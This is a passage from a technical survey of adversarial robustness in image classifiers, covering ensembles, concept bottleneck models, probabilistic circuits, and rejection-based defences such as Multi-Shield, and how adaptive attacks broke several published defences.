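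One of these was feature squeezing, which classifies a picture three times: as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing. It flags the picture as adversarial if the outputs differ too much. Against attackers who didn't know about it, the defence had detected adversarial examples among handwritten digits with 99.74% accuracy. Warren He and colleagues evaded it on every digit they tested. Colour reduction removes gradients, so they left it out of the gradient calculation and kept only the pictures that still evaded the full detector. Their perturbations were on average 23.3% larger than those needed to defeat colour reduction alone, the stronger of the defence's two parts.

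Another combination used a general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. Exactly ten specialists could output any given label, so the attacker had to make those ten and the general classifier agree on the same wrong label. Warren He and colleagues succeeded for every picture, with perturbations 81.2% longer than for a single classifier. If the 11 networks had been equally fragile and weakest in perpendicular directions, the perturbations would have had to be about 230% longer, so the networks evidently shared many weaknesses.

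The third test combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and rejected a CIFAR-10 picture if any of them flagged it. Fooling the classifier alone took an average L2 distance of 0.11, and fooling it along with all three detectors took 0.18, still well below the usual limit of 0.5. Adversarial examples made against one detector transferred to the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, while examples made against either of those two fooled the first more than 90% of the time. Low transfer in some directions did not prevent a joint attack that changed the picture only slightly, which is a reason for caution about CARE's transfer results.

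By 2020, most defence papers included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, using only known techniques. Three of the 13 combined several models.

The defense most like a concept pipeline used error-correcting codes, as CARE's attributes may in effect do. Each network learned to separate a different, randomly chosen group of classes from the rest. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at the usual L-infinity budget of about eight brightness levels. Accuracy was still nearly 40% when pixels could change by half the brightness scale, which was a warning sign. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to a numerically unstable series of calculations that destroyed the gradients. Removing those steps from the attack brought accuracy below 20%, and targeting every wrong label from several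 starting points brought it below 5%.

Another defence trained the members of an ensemble to disagree about the wrong classes. It had a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of only 2.5 levels, but the original attack had stopped too early. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different attack method brought it to 0%.

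The third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and attacked the average. The loss on this average isn't consistent, because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%. The KEMLP score above also replaces votes with probabilities.

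*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) similarly found that ensembles that apply different transformations to the input were less robust than expected under adaptive attacks.

### A voting rule that hid its own weakness

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence based on an argument very close to CARE's. They found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still mostly contain dog-like features. So they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results, which meant an attacker would have to fool all the layers consistently. They also gave the network each picture at several resolutions, with random noise added.

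Fort and Lakshminarayanan's voting rule, CrossMax, limits the influence of any overconfident layer. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is also 0. The final score for a class is the median across the layers or, in the released code, the third highest. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, close to or above the best results at the time.

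In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its public code and attacked it on 100 pictures from each dataset. The table shows the defence's accuracy as they improved the attack, at the usual L-infinity budget of eight levels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
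| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing the voting rule with a plain average when computing the attack caused the largest or second-largest drop on each dataset. With CrossMax, the layer that determines a class's score can change from one step to the next, so the gradient is not very useful for finding a change that fools the layers together. A plain average is smoother to attack, and the resulting pictures also fool the real defence. CrossMax had made the attack harder to find without making the classifier correspondingly more robust.

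A simple test could have revealed the problem earlier. The evaluators retrain the classifier's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then check whether the attack finds it. The original attack found it only 60% of the time.

Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence. The re-evaluation did not test the version with adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 78% on CIFAR-10. They hadn't released that model or its training code.

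### How much of this applies to concept pipelines?

KEMLP's 0-or-1 outputs and GrabCut's cut-outs block gradients in much the same way as CrossMax or EMPIR's majority vote, so an attacker can try the same substitutions. AutoAttack's results on *Ensemble everything everywhere* show that a strong standard attack can miss most of a defence's weaknesses.

In most of the ensembles, the attacker can push every network towards the same wrong label, whereas a concept pipeline requires different errors, which may need conflicting changes to the picture. The error-correcting codes are a partial exception, because their networks distinguished different groupings of classes and still failed together. But those groupings were random, while a real octagon detector could rely on a property that is hard to hide, especially if it measures the angles of the border instead of using a neural network. None of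 the broken ensembles had detectors of that kind, and neither does KEMLP.

Combining models usually forces the attacker to make a larger perturbation. He and colleagues needed perturbations that were 60% longer with the three detectors and 81% longer with the specialists. When each model is easy to fool, the longer perturbation is still tiny. But suppose adversarial training has hardened every model so that fooling any one of them takes a change of six levels. A joint attack that needed 60% more would take almost ten levels, beyond the usual budget of eight. Concept models may therefore help more in a pipeline whose parts are already robust. KEMLP's experiments don't test this, because they harden only the main model.

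A proper test would take a manageable amount of computing. On CARE's animal pipeline, an attack with 100 steps and 100 noisy copies needs as many network runs as a certificate does, but each run also has to compute gradients, so it would take a little under an hour per picture instead of about 16 minutes. Testing 100 pictures would take about three days on one processor. KEMLP uses fewer and much smaller networks. Both teams have published their code.

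## Can the concepts decide without a main model?

KEMLP, CARE and COLEP all give the main model a vote. A concept bottleneck model removes that vote by predicting concepts from the picture, then predicting the class from the concepts alone. It has to recognise a stop sign from findings such as "octagonal", "red" and "has the word STOP". KEMLP can end up working in nearly the same way, because training on flipped outputs can reduce its main model's weight to 0.

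### What the missing vote costs

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 to make classifiers easier to understand. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, explain that almost any image classifier can become one. Training forces one layer to match concept labels written by people, and a small final layer, often a weighted sum, turns the concept scores into a class. People can read the concepts and correct them. If a model wrongly detects a bone spur on a knee X-ray, a doctor can change that value and get a new diagnosis.

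Without a main model, an attacker can change the class only by changing the concept scores. But removing the main model also removes a vote that could have been right when a concept model was wrong. In the earlier worked example, the yes-or-no vote still gave the right answer when any one of its three models was fooled. If only the two octagon detectors vote, fooling either of them produces a tie.

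The concepts must also be enough to identify the class. A pipeline whose concept models detect only border shapes can still use its main model to tell "Speed Limit 50" from "Speed Limit 120", but a bottleneck with the same concepts can't tell them apart. Covering every distinction takes many concept labels, which are expensive to collect.

Bottlenecks sometimes get around this limit by accident. The final layer usually receives scores such as 0.93 instead of yes-or-no answers, and these scores can carry information unrelated to the concept. For example, a network might learn to score "red" slightly higher for one sign than for another. Sinha and Zhang call this concept leakage. It can improve accuracy, but it may also let an attacker change the class by shifting the scores so slightly that a person would still read them as the same concepts. Sinha and Zhang also cite work in which bottlenecks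 still predicted a concept after researchers had covered the relevant part of the picture.

### Changing the concepts but not the class

Early attacks on bottlenecks targeted the explanation. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that change the predicted concepts but not the predicted class. The erasure attack removes a concept the model had detected, the introduction attack adds one it hadn't, and the confounding attack does both.

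The tests used 500 pictures from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, knee X-rays and CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows how often an attack removed the targeted concept (or, for X-rays, greatly changed its value). "Joint" training teaches the network concepts and classes together, while "sequential" training teaches the concepts first, then the classes.

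| Attack and model | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the class, joint training | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Erasure, joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Erasure, sequential training | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Erasure, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The adversarial training in the last row targets the concept predictions. It helps a lot, but the attack still removes almost a quarter of the bird concepts.

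The first row, which is the most relevant to defence, shows that an ordinary attack on the class hardly ever removed the targeted concepts. In a pipeline with a main model, this would help the defence because the surviving concepts would contradict the false class. In a bottleneck, the class depends on the concept scores, so an attack that changes the class without removing concepts must work through smaller shifts in those scores. The evidence is mixed, however, because the ordinary attack left only 77% of the original bird concepts in place in the test of introduction attacks.

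### The same bottleneck can be more robust or less

Later results on class predictions seemed to conflict. Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottlenecks were more accurate than ordinary networks under weak and moderate attacks, while Sinha, Huai and colleagues had stressed how fragile the concepts were. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026) that such studies measured robustness to different kinds of change.

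To separate these, Hanwei Zhang and colleagues used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture. They gave the generator an internal layer representing 15 bird concepts. A latent-space attack changes the code, which alters the picture in ways that may not match any named concept. A concept-space attack changes the generator's concept values, which might alter a bird's colouring. Each picture goes to an ordinary classifier and to a bottleneck built on the same network design. Neither attack edits the bottleneck's own concept scores.

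The table shows accuracy under an attack optimised through the generator and the classifier together. Both models start at 100% because the test includes only pictures they agreed on.

| Attack | Strength | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent space | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept space | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept space | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

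The bottleneck is more robust to latent-space attacks and less robust to concept-space ones. Hanwei Zhang and colleagues suggest that it filters out some irrelevant variation but gives attackers a new target.

The filtering didn't help against random changes. Random latent noise at a strength of 0.3 changed 74.6% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 76.6% of the bottleneck's. Swapping five of the 15 concepts at random changed 77.7% and 80.1% of their answers, respectively. Of nine such comparisons, only the difference with five swapped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ordinary classifier also did better under randomized smoothing in latent space, with an average certified radius of 0.103 compared with the bottleneck's 0.092 at a noise level of 0.10.

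Whether a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more or less stable depends on the network. On a set of 20 everyday classes, half of them chosen to resemble the others, latent noise at a strength of 0.3 changed 8.0% of an ordinary ResNet-50's answers and 6.1% of its bottleneck version's. With a DenseNet-161, another standard design, the noise changed 6.7% of the ordinary version's answers and 10.0% of the bottleneck version's. Using more concepts didn't reliably help. With ten concepts swapped, a bottleneck with 27 concepts was slightly more stable than the ordinary classifier, and one with 36 was slightly less stable.

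All of these images came from generators, and the attacks didn't edit pixels directly, so the results can't be compared with robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also don't show how a bottleneck would handle stickers on a real sign.

### Attacking the final layer

When the final layer is a weighted sum, a formula gives the smallest change in the concept scores that makes a chosen wrong class overtake the right one. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, uses it to measure how exposed a bottleneck is:

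distance = (lead of the right class) / (length of the difference between the two classes' weights)

Suppose the right class leads by 0.6, and the two classes' weights differ by 0.2 on each of nine concepts. The vector of weight differences has length 0.6, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0. The attacker can reach the boundary by shifting each of the nine scores by 0.33, which may not flip a single concept from "present" to "absent".

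Sridhar trained a bottleneck on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and found an average distance of 0.46. The paper's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances.

| Strength of the reward | Clean accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

The paper's abstract reports a distance above 4,200 together with an accuracy loss of only 2.2%. In the results, however, accuracy falls by more than ten percentage points at that distance, and the loss of about two points occurs at a distance of 14.3.

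Both distances are too large to be the true distance to the nearest change of class, so the calculation must be measuring something else. Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If two pictures are assigned different classes, they can't both be more than half that distance, about 8.8, from the nearest change of class. An average of 14.3 is therefore impossible for a classifier that correctly sorts 70% of pictures into 15 species, unless a few species make up nearly all the pictures.

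SPECTRA's extra reward also depends only on the final layer's weights and the labelled concepts, so it doesn't directly make the concept predictions harder to change. Sridhar argues that a larger change in concepts requires a larger change in the picture, because there is a limit to how much a given change in the picture can change the network's outputs. But that limit can be very high in a deep network, and the paper's only evidence from altered pictures is two examples.

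### Summing over combinations of attributes

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a calculation that can tolerate some wrong concepts. It builds on an earlier model, the neural probabilistic circuit, which groups concepts into attributes, such as colour or shape, each with several possible values. Neural networks estimate the probability of each value, and a probabilistic circuit (a network of additions and multiplications) gives the probability of each class for any combination of values. Unlike COLEP's circuits, which use hand-written rules, this one learns from data.

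The model adds up every possible combination a:

P(class y) = Σ_a [ P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(a_K) ] × P(y given a)

The product in brackets is the combination's weight. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the attributes are independent once the picture is known.

Under this assumption, Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't change the circuit's class probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities. They measure change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If an attack can change each of three attributes by at most 0.1, it can change the class by at most their sum, 0.3. A weighted sum with large weights, by contrast, can amplify an attack.

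Any fixed table of class probabilities would give the same guarantee as a circuit, because the formula is a weighted average of those probabilities and averaging can't enlarge a difference. The guarantee is also weak when an attack completely reverses an attribute, because the limit then rises to 1 and the class can change completely.

### A neighbourhood for each class

Chen and Zhao's robust version, RNPC, uses the same networks and circuit but combines them differently. It treats each class's usual attributes as a codeword, so a combination of attributes with a few errors still counts towards the nearest class.

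The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ. Suppose there are only two classes, one with the attributes (0,0,0) and the other with (2,2,2). They differ on all three attributes, so their distance is 3. The radius is (d − 1)/2, rounded down, where d is the smallest distance between any two classes. In this example, the radius is 1, so the neighbourhood of the first class includes (0,0,0) and every combination with one wrong attribute, such as (2,0,0).

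Suppose a picture belongs to the first class and the networks give the correct value of each attribute a probability of 0.9. An attacker then alters the picture so that, for one or two attributes, the networks give the value 2 a probability of 0.95.

| Attributes attacked | Weight in the neighbourhood of (0,0,0) | Weight in the neighbourhood of (2,2,2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.03 | right |
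| One | 0.82 | 0.18 | right |
| Two | 0.09 | 0.91 | wrong |

With one attribute attacked, the original formula puts 77% of the weight on (2,0,0). No training picture had that combination, so the circuit's class prediction for it is a guess. If the circuit gives the right class a probability of 0.3 or less, the final answer is wrong. RNPC avoids this guess by counting (2,0,0) towards (0,0,0). For these two classes, its rule is much like a majority vote of three attribute models.

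In general, RNPC calculates a score for each class y and then scales the scores to add up to 1:

score(y) = Σ_c P(attributes fall in the neighbourhood of class c) × Σ_a P(y given a)

The inner sum covers only the common combinations a of class c, which also saves time. With five digits as attributes, the original formula covers 100,000 combinations, while RNPC needs the circuit's output for only ten in the test below. RNPC ran the test set in 8.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 for the original formula.

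Because the inner sum is not an average, classes with a larger number of common combinations get higher scores. When Chen and Zhao made the neighbourhoods so large that each covered every combination, accuracy fell to 29.9%. This matches the formula, which should then always choose the one class that has three of the ten combinations. At normal radii, this bias could still matter under attack, when the probabilities of two neighbourhoods are closer together.

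### What the bounds prove

Chen and Zhao bound the change in RNPC's output by the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's probability. In the example with one attacked attribute, the wrong neighbourhood's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.18, a relative change of more than 5. The change in output is measured by total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here even though the answer stays right.

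To compare RNPC with the original formula, they add an assumption of ε-differential privacy. Here it means that no perturbation within the budget can change the probability of an attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, they prove these limits:

- for RNPC, α = e^(Kε) − 1
- for the original formula, α × N/2, where N is the number of possible combinations

Three digits have 1,000 combinations, so the limit for the original formula is 500 times as large. Chen and Zhao present this as a sign that RNPC is more robust.

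The gap comes from a loose step in the derivation. Under the same assumptions, no combination's probability can change by more than α times its original value. The original probabilities add up to 1, so the changes add up to at most α. Total variation distance is half that sum, so the original formula's limit is α/2, which is lower than RNPC's. Neither limit shows which method is more robust in practice. In the experiment meant to illustrate the theorem, ε was 0.5. With three attributes, that makes α about 3.5, so RNPC's limit is again useless.

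Another theorem shows that even a perfectly trained RNPC may not match the true class probabilities on clean pictures, because it treats unusual combinations as errors. The loss of accuracy was negligible in the experiments, where RNPC had at least 99.3% clean accuracy on every dataset.

### Results on digits and faces

The evidence for RNPC is therefore mainly experimental. Each MNIST-Add5 image shows five handwritten digits side by side, and the task is to add them. The attacker has full access to the digit networks and targets one digit at a time. At an L-infinity budget of 0.11 (about 28 brightness levels), recognition accuracy for the attacked digit fell to nearly 0%. RNPC still gave the right sum more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 40% for the original formula.

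RNPC's advantage depends on how many digits the attacker targets. On MNIST-Add5, which has a radius of 2, RNPC was 37% more accurate than the best alternative when two digits were attacked. On MNIST-Add3, which has three digits and a radius of 1, its advantage reached 45% when one digit was attacked. RNPC stayed ahead when the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius, but its advantage tended to shrink. On a set of synthetic faces with eight attributes, RNPC and the original formula performed almost identically.

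Attacking only one digit favours the defence. An L-infinity budget applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker who uses the full budget on one digit can still use it on the other four. The attacks also targeted the digit predictions, not the final sum. An attacker who knew the rule could optimise against RNPC's final score directly.

Chen and Zhao also restricted the datasets to guarantee the distances. Each digit set has only ten combinations, and no two of them share a digit in the same position. Any single digit identifies the whole combination, so the model doesn't have to add the digits. The five digits act as five copies of the same message, which is ideal for error correction. If the datasets allowed all combinations, changing one digit would change the sum, so the smallest distance would be 1 and the radius 0.

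### How an attack on one attribute spreads

Real road signs have the same problem. With colour, shape, symbol and text as attributes, the full GTSRB dataset has a smallest distance of 1, so RNPC can't guarantee that it will correct even one error. Chen and Zhao selected 29 of the 43 sign types and merged them into four groups: speed limits, priority road signs, warnings and directions. This raised the smallest distance to 3 and the radius to 1, but the task no longer involves telling "Speed Limit 50" from "Speed Limit 120".

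Even on this easier task, RNPC did about as well as the original formula. Both beat two other bottleneck designs under small perturbations, but their advantage faded as the budget grew. The reason seems to be what Chen and Zhao call attack propagation, in which attacking any one attribute also made the networks much worse at recognising the others. In this dataset, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so a network can learn to use the diamond shape as evidence for the colour. A perturbation that hides the shape then damages both predictions, and a radius of 1 cannot correct two errors.

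Shared failures of this kind also broke the earlier defence based on error-correcting codes. Using separate networks doesn't prevent them, since Chen and Zhao trained one for each attribute and the failures still occurred.

Adversarial training reduces the problem. Chen and Zhao attacked a randomly chosen attribute during training, for example changing the colour while keeping the correct shape label. The networks then relied less on one attribute to predict another, and attacks spread less. Both RNPC and the original formula became more robust than the other bottlenecks. But Chen and Zhao describe this training only for their own attribute networks, so the other designs might have improved with it too.

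They also suggest increasing the distance by repeating an attribute. Listing the second attribute twice turns (0,0) and (0,1) into (0,0,0) and (0,1,1), which raises the distance from 1 to 2. In theory, more copies would increase the radius, but if all the copies come from the same network, one successful attack changes them all. New attributes would help more if they depend on different features of the picture.

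### Parts of a picture and groups of concepts

Part-based models also classify from intermediate findings. One network divides the picture into parts, such as a bird's head, wings and tail, and a small classifier predicts the species from the resulting map. Unlike a plain list of concepts, the map records where each part is, so a wing in an impossible place could count against an answer.

Prototype-based networks do something similar without part labels, by comparing patches of a picture with patches stored from training. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored bird patches in one such network with patches of cars. After they retrained the final layer, the best version still identified birds with 85.7% accuracy, down from 87.2%. A model can therefore appear to classify by parts while using features that have little to do with them. Baniecki and Biecek argue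 that concept bottlenecks resist this manipulation because training ties each concept to a human label.

Labels don't protect a bottleneck if an attacker can alter the training data. In a concept-level backdoor attack, the attacker plants a particular set of concept values, called a trigger, in some training examples so that the trained model predicts the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger appears. ConceptGuard, a defence that Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the concepts into groups, trains a classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. If the trigger's concepts fall into two of five groups, the other three classifiers don't use them and can outvote the two that do. Adversarial examples are a different threat, because a perturbation made after training can change concepts in every group at once.

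## Should disagreement change the answer or withhold it?

Most of the pipelines so far give an answer even when their models contradict each other. They could instead abstain, which means returning no answer and passing the case to a person or a backup system. Researchers also call this rejection. The decision rule needs a disagreement score D(x) and a threshold τ:

output the main model's label if D(x) ≤ τ, otherwise abstain

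D can simply be 0 when two models agree and 1 when they don't, or it can measure how badly the outputs break a set of rules.

### How to score a system that can refuse

Suppose a main model and two concept models each vote for a label. One pipeline follows the majority, and another answers only when all three agree. The table gives invented results for 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures. When more than one model is wrong about a picture, they all choose the same wrong label.

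| Models that are wrong | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | right | right |
| One | 8 | 60 | right | no answer |
| Two | 2 | 20 | wrong | no answer |
| Three | 0 | 10 | wrong | wrong |

Which pipeline looks better depends on the measure.

| Measure | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, with rejections as errors | 98% | 90% |
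| Rejection rate on clean pictures | 0% | 10% |
| Attacked pictures answered correctly | 70% | 10% |
| Attacked pictures answered correctly or rejected | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the attacked pictures it accepts | 70% | 50% |

Papers on abstention usually report the fourth measure as "robust accuracy", which counts an attack as defeated if the system refuses to answer. A system that rejected every input would score 100%, so the clean rejection rate has to appear next to robust accuracy.

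Assigning a penalty to each refusal makes the two pipelines comparable. *ATRO* (2020), a training method for classifiers that can refuse to answer, sets the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for a refusal, and assumes that the attacker tries to maximize the total. On the attacked pictures above, the total is 30 for the majority vote and 10 + 80c for unanimity, so unanimity does better if c is below 1/4. On the clean pictures, c has to be below 1/5.

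### Catching errors takes less redundancy than correcting them

Abstention has a limited mathematical advantage. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a system that correctly answers or rejects every input perturbed by up to ε can be turned into a classifier that correctly answers every input perturbed by up to ε/2.

If the system rejects an attacked picture, the new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's label for that picture. The original picture is in this range, so the search succeeds. Everything in the range is also within ε of the original, so any accepted picture has the right label. The search is far too slow to run on a neural network, but it needs no extra training data. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a slow system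 that answers or rejects correctly at ε.

The same relation holds for error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. In the earlier example with two classes and three attributes, RNPC could correct one wrong attribute, while a version that rejected every combination that didn't exactly match a class would detect two.

The theorem can also be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detection defences and found that 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Most of these defences had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to evade the detector. Certified results, which a weak attack can't inflate, fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255,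 and one system with rejection had 37% at 8/255.

### Multi-Shield: a second opinion from a vision-language model

Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, describe a defence called Multi-Shield, which they first released in 2024. It compares an image classifier with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP receives the picture and a caption for each class, such as "Picture of a parrot", and the best match is its prediction. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular set of classes (although the CIFAR-10 tests used a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10). The disagreement score is

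R(x) = (CLIP's highest caption score) − (CLIP's score for the classifier's label)

The score is zero when the two models agree, and Multi-Shield abstains whenever the score is above zero. It compares two models that learned the same task in different ways, without using concepts or logical rules. Two conflicting votes give no majority, so a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

The tests cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL-10, Caltech-101 (objects), Food-101 (dishes) and Oxford-IIIT Pets. Nine of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers were already hardened, mostly by adversarial training, and one was undefended. Villani and colleagues fine-tuned three ordinary networks for each of the other four datasets. They used AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on every dataset, which is twice the usual budget for ImageNet.

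The ordinary attack targets only the classifier. The adaptive attack searches for an image that the classifier mislabels while R(x) stays at zero, so CLIP must also give the same wrong label. The table uses the published scores for five of the classifiers and lists wrong answers separately from refusals.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, alone → with CLIP | Wrong under attack, alone | Ordinary attack: right / rejected / wrong | Wrong under adaptive attack |
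|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.8% → 92.7% | 100% | 0% / 91.8% / 8.2% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 88.7% → 87.0% | 33.2% | 66.1% / 27.2% / 6.7% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 75.1% → 67.1% | 73.0% | 25.9% / 63.5% / 10.6% | 67.5% |
| Caltech-101, ordinary ResNet-50 | 97.2% → 90.5% | 99.7% | 0.3% / 96.8% / 2.9% | 28.7% |
| Caltech-101, ordinary vision transformer | 96.5% → 90.1% | 100% | 0% / 94.8% / 5.2% | 60.8% |

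Under the ordinary attack, Multi-Shield replaces most wrong answers with refusals. It can't produce more right answers because it never replaces the classifier's label with a different one. The reported robust accuracy of 91.8% for the undefended CIFAR-10 network consists entirely of refusals.

Tramèr's check would have raised doubts about Multi-Shield's score of 91.8%. Its clean errors and wrong answers under attack total at most 15.5%, which implies a classifier with at least 84.5% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255. The best classifier known in 2021, without extra training data, reached about 79%. Under the adaptive attack, Multi-Shield's score falls to 20.4%.

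For hardened classifiers, the gain that remains under the adaptive attack is small, averaging 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy falls by about 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the defence therefore does more harm on ordinary images than good under attack, unless a refusal is much less harmful than an error.

The ordinary networks on the four smaller datasets score much higher, up to 74.4%, but perhaps only because the adaptive attack is weak there. With the Caltech-101 ResNet-50, it leaves 67% of pictures correctly classified, whereas the ordinary attack leaves 0.3%. Requiring the two models to agree evidently stops the attack from finding errors it could otherwise find easily. A better optimiser might find many of them.

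The type of network also matters, as the vision transformer has the lowest score under the adaptive attack on all four datasets. The image encoders that Villani and colleagues name for CLIP are also vision transformers, so a transformer classifier probably shares more weaknesses with CLIP than a ResNet does. This is direct but limited evidence for pairing different kinds of models.

Villani and colleagues also tested Deep Neural Rejection, an older method that rejects pictures whose internal features look unusual. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it scored 96.1% under the ordinary attack, better than Multi-Shield, but 0% under an adaptive one.

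Newer detectors use CLIP without having it predict a class. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares each picture with ten captions such as "An image with corrupted pixels", using 200 clean pictures as a reference. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a small network on CLIP's responses to many general captions, and includes attacks that target the detector. Krakover and colleagues score their detector by AUC, which summarises how well it separates clean from attacked pictures over all thresholds. Tramèr points out that a single AUC figure gives no useful bound on robust accuracy, so it can't show how either approach compares with Multi-Shield.

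### Broken rules as a sign of attack

Disagreement can also mean that one network's outputs don't make sense together. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, work with networks that give each picture several labels, such as "zebra", "mammal" and "black stripes". They turn logical rules between the labels into a penalty. For "if it is a cat, it is an animal", the penalty is

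cat × (1 − animal)

where each word stands for the network's score for that label, from 0 to 1. If an attacker raises "cat" to 0.9 on a picture of a motorbike and "animal" stays at 0.1, the penalty is 0.81. If the attacker also raises "animal" to 0.95, it falls to 0.045.

The system adds up the penalties and rejects the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set this threshold so that the system rejects about 10% of unmodified validation pictures. An attacker could satisfy every "if" rule by pushing all the scores to zero, so the rules also require at least one main label to be present, and a violation of that rule counts ten times as much. Adding the same penalty to the training loss can teach the network to give consistent labels on normal pictures.

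Their tests use two kinds of attacker. One doesn't know the rules or have access to the network, so it transfers attacks from a substitute network of the same design. The other knows everything and adds the rule penalty to the attack's objective, so that the false labels satisfy the rules. The table shows accuracy on a set of animal pictures with 33 labels, seven of them species, at an L2 budget of 0.5. Rejected attacks count as successes for the defence.

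| Use of the rules | Clean | Transfer attack, rules unknown | Full access, rules known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| Training only | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| Rejection only | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| Training and rejection | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |

The rules help against both attackers, but far more against the one who doesn't know them. Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, shows this with one picture of an albatross, which both attackers get the system to label "ostrich". The attacker who doesn't know the rules leaves the penalty above the threshold, so the system rejects the picture. The attacker who knows them keeps adjusting the picture after the label changes, until the penalty drops below the threshold.

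Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't have the rules. That may be true for a specialised industrial process, but some rules are easy to guess, such as that zebras have stripes. The 60.7% is also probably too high. When the network used the rules only for rejection, a standard attack that didn't use the rules but had a better optimiser reduced accuracy to 36.8%, compared with 39.3% under the attack that used them. An obvious next step would be to add the rule penalty to that optimiser.

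How much rejection helps depends heavily on the quality of the rules. On CIFAR-100, the rules mostly connect the 100 classes to 20 broader groups. Fooled networks often predicted a wrong class together with its matching group, which breaks no rule. When the attacker had full access and knew the rules, rejection raised accuracy only from 31.4% to 37.6% for the network that had also been trained with the rules.

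### What if the attacker wants a refusal?

An attacker may not care whether a car misreads a sign or fails to read it. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign and then can't determine how to react. They object that the usual measure counts the rejection as a success.

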